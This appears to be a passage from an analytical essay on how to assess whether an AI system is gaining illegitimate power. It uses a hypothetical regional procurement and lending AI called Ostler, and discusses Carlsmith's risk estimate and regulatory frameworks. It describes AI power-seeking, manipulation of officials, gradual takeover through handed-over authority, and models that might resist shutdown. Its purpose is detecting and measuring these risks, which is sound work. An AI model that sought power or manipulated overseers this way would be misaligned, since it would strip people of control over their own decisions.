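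Creators also decide how many AI systems there are. Finnveden observed that a state that paid every AI a basic income could go bankrupt, because someone could make more of them. Similarly, if each copy of a model had a vote, a company could win an election by renting computers to run more copies. Announcing a rule in advance can therefore be disastrous even if the rule is fair to everyone who exists, because people can respond by creating more AIs.

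The example of the identical robots concerns what people would owe to AI systems that already exist and are known to be like humans. It doesn't show that anyone should create AI systems whose experiences and values are unknown. Barnett himself favours caution and would extend freedoms to AI systems gradually, because people have far more experience of how children turn out than of how AI systems do.

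Barnett's own account of how things might go wrong also makes a peaceful beginning less reassuring, because its early stages would look exactly like the transfer he hopes for. In a 2023 comment that Kulveit quotes, he described people retiring and handing the real power to AI systems while keeping their titles. The systems' values then drift, and eventually the systems decide to stop listening to humans. Barnett has since explained that he objects to violent takeovers and not to voluntary transfers, but this scenario is still his best guess at how AI could go badly.

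Waiting also has drawbacks. Barnett argues that faster progress in AI could bring medical advances that save billions of lives, and if some AI systems already have interests that matter, delay could wrong them too. But a government that has waited too long can still grant AI systems property rights, and perhaps pay compensation. Granting the rights too early may be harder to reverse, because the government may then need the new owners' permission.

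## How to assess a particular case

The six questions are easier to answer about one system in one place than about AI in general. In an imaginary region with 1,200 firms and nine councils, an AI system called Ostler buys supplies for the firms and councils, decides which firms get loans from the regional lender, and writes the councils' letters and notices to residents. A company owns Ostler and charges a fee for it. A councillor claims that Ostler is taking over the region.

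That claim is too vague to test. A better version is that within ten years Ostler will decide which local firms survive, for purposes of its own, and that the councils will be unable to stop it. It would do this through its hold over orders and credit, or by misleading officials. Each part could turn out to be false. All the regional figures below are illustrative.

### Motive and money

Investigators could test whether Ostler favours its own expansion by giving it 200 purchasing decisions, each between two equally good options, and flipping a coin to decide which option would also give Ostler more work or more data. A system with no such preference would pick the expanding option about 100 times. If Ostler picked it 140 times, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result. A result near 100 would be evidence against the preference, as would a record of recommending cheaper arrangements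 that left Ostler with less to do.

Even a result of 140 would not show whether the motive was Ostler's or the company's. The company earns more when Ostler does more, and may have trained it to promote its own use. Investigators should therefore repeat the test with options that would benefit Ostler but not the company, such as more freedom to act without approval at no extra fee.

A result alone doesn't establish a motive, though people often infer one from it. Ostler's share of the region's purchasing may have grown from a tenth to two-thirds in five years, but that would also happen if it were cheap and good at its job.

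The amount of money an AI system spends doesn't show how much power it has. Ostler places $900 million of orders a year, but the firms would have bought most of the same things from the same sellers anyway. To estimate how much spending it redirects, the firms could ask experienced buyers to choose sellers for a random sample of orders without seeing Ostler's choices. Suppose the buyers disagree with Ostler on 6 per cent of the spending, while two human buyers disagree with each other on 4 per cent. The extra 2 per cent comes to $18 million a year. If that money is scattered among hundreds of sellers, it gives Ostler little power. If most of it goes to firms whose owners then lobby for Ostler's contract, the claim that Ostler has gained power is much stronger.

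### Leverage and manipulation

Ostler's leverage over a firm depends on the firm's next best option, as with the hospital's scan-reading service, and not on how much the firm saves by using Ostler. Investigators should therefore find out what rival services offer and which model each one runs on, since three brands that share one model may all fail or refuse at once.

The best evidence would come from a drill in which ten firms and one council stopped using Ostler for a month. If their deliveries arrived and they paid their staff on time, that would count strongly against the claim. But a firm that can replace its purchasing software in a week may need months to find another lender. Investigators should check whether firms that leave the purchasing service are refused loans more often than similar firms that stay. If they are, Ostler has more leverage than purchasing or lending alone would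 give it.

The usual mistake in assessing manipulation is to infer real-world influence from a laboratory effect. In the strongest experiments, AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points out of 100. If only 5 per cent of residents ever discuss a local issue with Ostler, that effect would shift the region's average by 0.65 points, and most of the shift would probably fade. A council could measure the effect of Ostler's letters directly. When it plans to close a swimming pool, for example, it could send Ostler's letter to a random half of households and a clerk's letter to the rest, then compare how many people in each group object.

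Ostler could still have influenced officials even if it had little effect on residents. The councils' finance officers work with it every day, much as the analysts in Anthropic's trial worked with an agent whose choices they mostly adopted. Investigators could repeat the trial's coin flips on harmless decisions, such as which of two equally good paper suppliers to use. They should also check what Ostler told the officers. If its reasons were true and left out nothing important, it was persuading them, and the claim of manipulation is weaker.

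### Reversal and legitimacy

Suppose the councils' contract lets them leave with 90 days' notice. They may still be unable to leave in practice, so investigators should ask whether anyone has ever exported the records, who on the staff can still assess a loan, and when they last assessed one.

The opposite mistake is to call dependence permanent whenever ending it would be expensive. If replacing Ostler would take two years and cost $30 million, about 3 per cent of one year's purchasing, the councils could do it, even if they hated to. It would then be false to claim that they couldn't stop Ostler.

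A satisfaction survey is weak evidence of legitimacy. It would show that Ostler's customers were happy but would leave out the firms that lost their council orders because they never joined. It would be more useful to know whether a firm can appeal a refused loan to a human panel, and how often the panel overturns the decision. A panel that reversed 8 per cent of refusals would be some evidence that Ostler was accountable to someone. A refusal alone isn't evidence of domination, since a human lender would also turn down a firm with terrible accounts.

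### Warning signs

In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He cares most about the trend, because each handover may make sense on its own while nobody adds them up. Moon and Boudreaux point out that existing tests of AI systems cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but mostly not how AI affects who makes decisions. They suggest that bodies such as the American standards agency NIST could measure this too.

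In the region, the measurements might look like this:

| Sign | How to measure it | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Share of recommendations that staff change | 9% | 2% |
| Errors caught | Bad recommendations that staff reject, out of 50 planted by auditors | 41 | 12 |
| Time to decide | Median time between a recommendation and its approval | 14 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Time to switch | Length of a real move to another supplier, in a drill | 3 weeks | 5 months |
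| Income through one system | Share of firms' income that depends on Ostler's orders or loans | 15% | 55% |
| Who sets the options | Share of the options before officials that only Ostler proposed | 20% | 90% |

The first row would be ambiguous without the second. Staff might override Ostler less often because it had improved, but in that case they should still catch planted errors. If they catch only 12 of the 50, they have probably stopped checking.

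Some firms may also be in more danger than the average suggests. If 55 per cent of all income depends on Ostler, some firms may depend on it for almost all of theirs, and they would be the first to face a demand. For the last row, auditors could show officials a random sample of the options Ostler discarded. If officials would have preferred one of these in a fifth of cases, Ostler is deciding more than its formal role suggests.

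Councils should choose their limits before they sign the contract. If they agree at the start to hire a second supplier once switching away from Ostler would take more than six weeks, they won't have to argue about it later, when Ostler is convenient and a second supplier looks like a waste of money.

### Turning the answers into a probability

Suppose the investigators put these probabilities on the steps:

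| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ostler has a motive to gain power by these means | 0.5 |
| It gets the resources it needs and gains leverage | 0.3 |
| It manipulates people into the decisions it wants | 0.3 |
| Its power lasts | 0.4 |
| Its power is illegitimate | 0.8 |

The argument needs only one of leverage and manipulation. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one works with probability 0.51. The total is

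0.5 × 0.51 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.08

But gaining leverage and misleading officials may depend on each other. Perhaps Ostler can gain leverage only by misleading officials into long contracts, and can mislead only officials who already rely on it. Then either both succeed or both fail. The probability that both succeed is 0.3, and the total falls to about 0.05. If the two never succeed together, the probability that one of them succeeds is 0.6, and the total is about 0.10.

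Someone who objects to losing control even on fair terms would leave out the last step. The chance that Ostler gains lasting power of any kind is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.4, or about 0.10, if the means are independent.

Steps can also depend on a common cause. Suppose the investigators think Ostler is equally likely to be a strong system or a mediocre one. If it is strong, at least one of the two means works with probability 0.82, and its power lasts with probability 0.7. If it is mediocre, the figures are 0.20 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.51 and 0.4, but multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer. The chance that Ostler gains power and keeps it is

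0.5 × (0.82 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

instead of 0.51 × 0.4 ≈ 0.20, and the total rises from 0.08 to about 0.12. If Ostler has already gained power, it is probably the strong system, so its power is more likely to last than the investigators would have guessed beforehand.

In a long argument, it is hard to keep estimating each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have already happened. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent, but Trump won. *The multiple stage fallacy* suggests that Silver probably judged the later stages as they looked at the start, rather than as they would look once Trump had won the earlier ones. Even high probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied. As *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*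 points out, five stages at 80 per cent each come to only about one in three.

The same thing could happen to the investigators' figure of 0.4 for lasting power. Someone might split it into four steps, in which the auditors, the rival suppliers, the courts and the voters each fail to stop Ostler. If they give each failure a seemingly moderate probability of 0.6, the product is 0.13, and the total drops from 0.08 to under 0.03, although nothing about the region has changed. But if the auditors have failed, the others may not know there is a problem, so their failures would be more likely. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.93, the four steps multiply to 0.4 again.

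The conclusion of a longer argument can even be more likely. For leverage alone, the probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.05. Adding manipulation as an alternative makes the argument longer and raises the total to 0.08. An argument from force could have only two steps, but if Ostler would choose force with probability 0.1 and win with probability 0.3, the result is only 0.03.

### Carlsmith's estimate

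The best-known estimate of this kind is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
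| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have it but look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

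These probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. He warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals of roughly 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had in mind.

Carlsmith's method suits Ostler better than his premises do. His fourth premise requires enormous damage, which one would expect from a system that uses force but not from one that grows rich by selling people things they want. He was also concerned only with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people. He thought sharing power with AI might eventually be right if people chose it deliberately and understood the choice.

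He knew that multiplying the probabilities of many stages could mislead him, so he also tried a version with three premises, which he put at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He doubted that this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also noted that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. A catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so he regarded his figure as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

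Some critics think the structure makes the estimate too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which all six conditions must hold, with that of the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he should ask how they could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

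The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether every safeguard is needed or any one is enough. Suppose there are five safeguards, such as regular drills and honest audits, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working. If the region stays in control only when all five work, the chance of that is 59 per cent, so the risk is 41 per cent. If any one of them would be enough to stop Ostler, the risk is 1 in 100,000. Neither assumption is right in general, so an investigator has to find out whether each safeguard is necessary, sufficient or neither.

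Bates, by contrast, argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that properly accounting for uncertainty makes low-risk worlds more likely than people believe. Suppose an argument has three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. But in seven of the eight possible cases, at least one step has a probability of 0.1, so the risk is about 8 per cent or less. In the eighth case the risk is 73 per cent, which raises the average.

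This is a good reason to look for the step that would make a particular system safe. But it doesn't lower the average, and a council should use the average when deciding how much to spend on precautions.

### What each safeguard changes

The same arithmetic shows where a safeguard would help most. Halving one probability at a time, with the two means independent, gives:

| Probability halved | New total |
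|---|---|
| None | 0.082 |
| Leverage, from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.065 |
| Manipulation, from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.065 |
| Motive, from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.041 |
| Lasting power, from 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.041 |
| Illegitimacy, from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.041 |

Blocking only economic means or only manipulation helps less because Ostler can still use the other. Even if the region ruled out manipulation completely, the risk would still be about 0.05. Halving illegitimacy differs from the other changes because an appeals panel might make Ostler's power fairer without reducing it.

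Competition and interoperability rules let customers move their data and connect rival services, which makes leverage less likely and probably lasting power too. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch, normally within 30 days after a notice period. It probably covers many AI services sold over the internet, but a new supplier can't recreate a loan officer's skills from exported files. Von Thun wants governments to go further by stopping large companies from favouring their own agents and requiring agents to act in their users' interests.

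Spending limits reduce the resources Ostler can use to gain leverage. A limit on single payments is easy to get round, because if the limit were $50,000, Ostler could split a $140,000 order into three. The councils should also cap the total it can pay any one seller in a month.

Human sign-off could reduce leverage and manipulation, but it may do almost nothing. An official who approves 300 payments a day at 40 seconds each probably catches very little. Sign-off would work better if she made her own decisions on a random sample of payments before seeing Ostler's decisions. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. This requirement doesn't cover loans to companies, so most of Ostler's borrowers would fall outside it.

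The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, in force since February 2025, affects how likely manipulation is. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies if a technique has either this objective or this effect, so a regulator would not have to prove Ostler's objective. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban doesn't cover leverage or honest persuasion, and it can be enforced only if someone notices the manipulation.

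The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers developers of the most capable models. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as large populations. This assessment could help with Ostler if the developer of the underlying model has signed, but it may not cover how a particular region uses the model.

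Some developers have also set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. At the same time, it extended its framework to misaligned models that might resist shutdown. The manipulation threshold covers misuse by people, so a model that manipulated officials for its own ends would fit better under the extension for misaligned models.

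OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs the company's most serious risks, once included a persuasion threshold. Its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument for this change unconvincing. He reports that OpenAI's model o3, in its evaluation, recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

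Persuasion still seems to be outside that framework, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the older framework. It had apparently not published a new version by 18 November, when it described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

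OpenAI prefers to monitor models for manipulation after release instead of testing them beforehand. This has some merit, since laboratory results have predicted real influence poorly. But monitoring can detect a change only if someone measured what people did before the release, and customers may already depend on the model by the time monitoring begins.

The probability that the system has a motive to gain power is the hardest for outsiders to change, because it depends on how the developer trains the model. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its rules for model behaviour to make human agency one of five core values, so that models help people make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules.

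None of these thresholds measures how much a region depends on a model. OpenAI's newer framework defines systemic risk as severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ostler could gain control of the region's credit over ten years without any such incident, so the councils would have to run the drills and plant the errors themselves.
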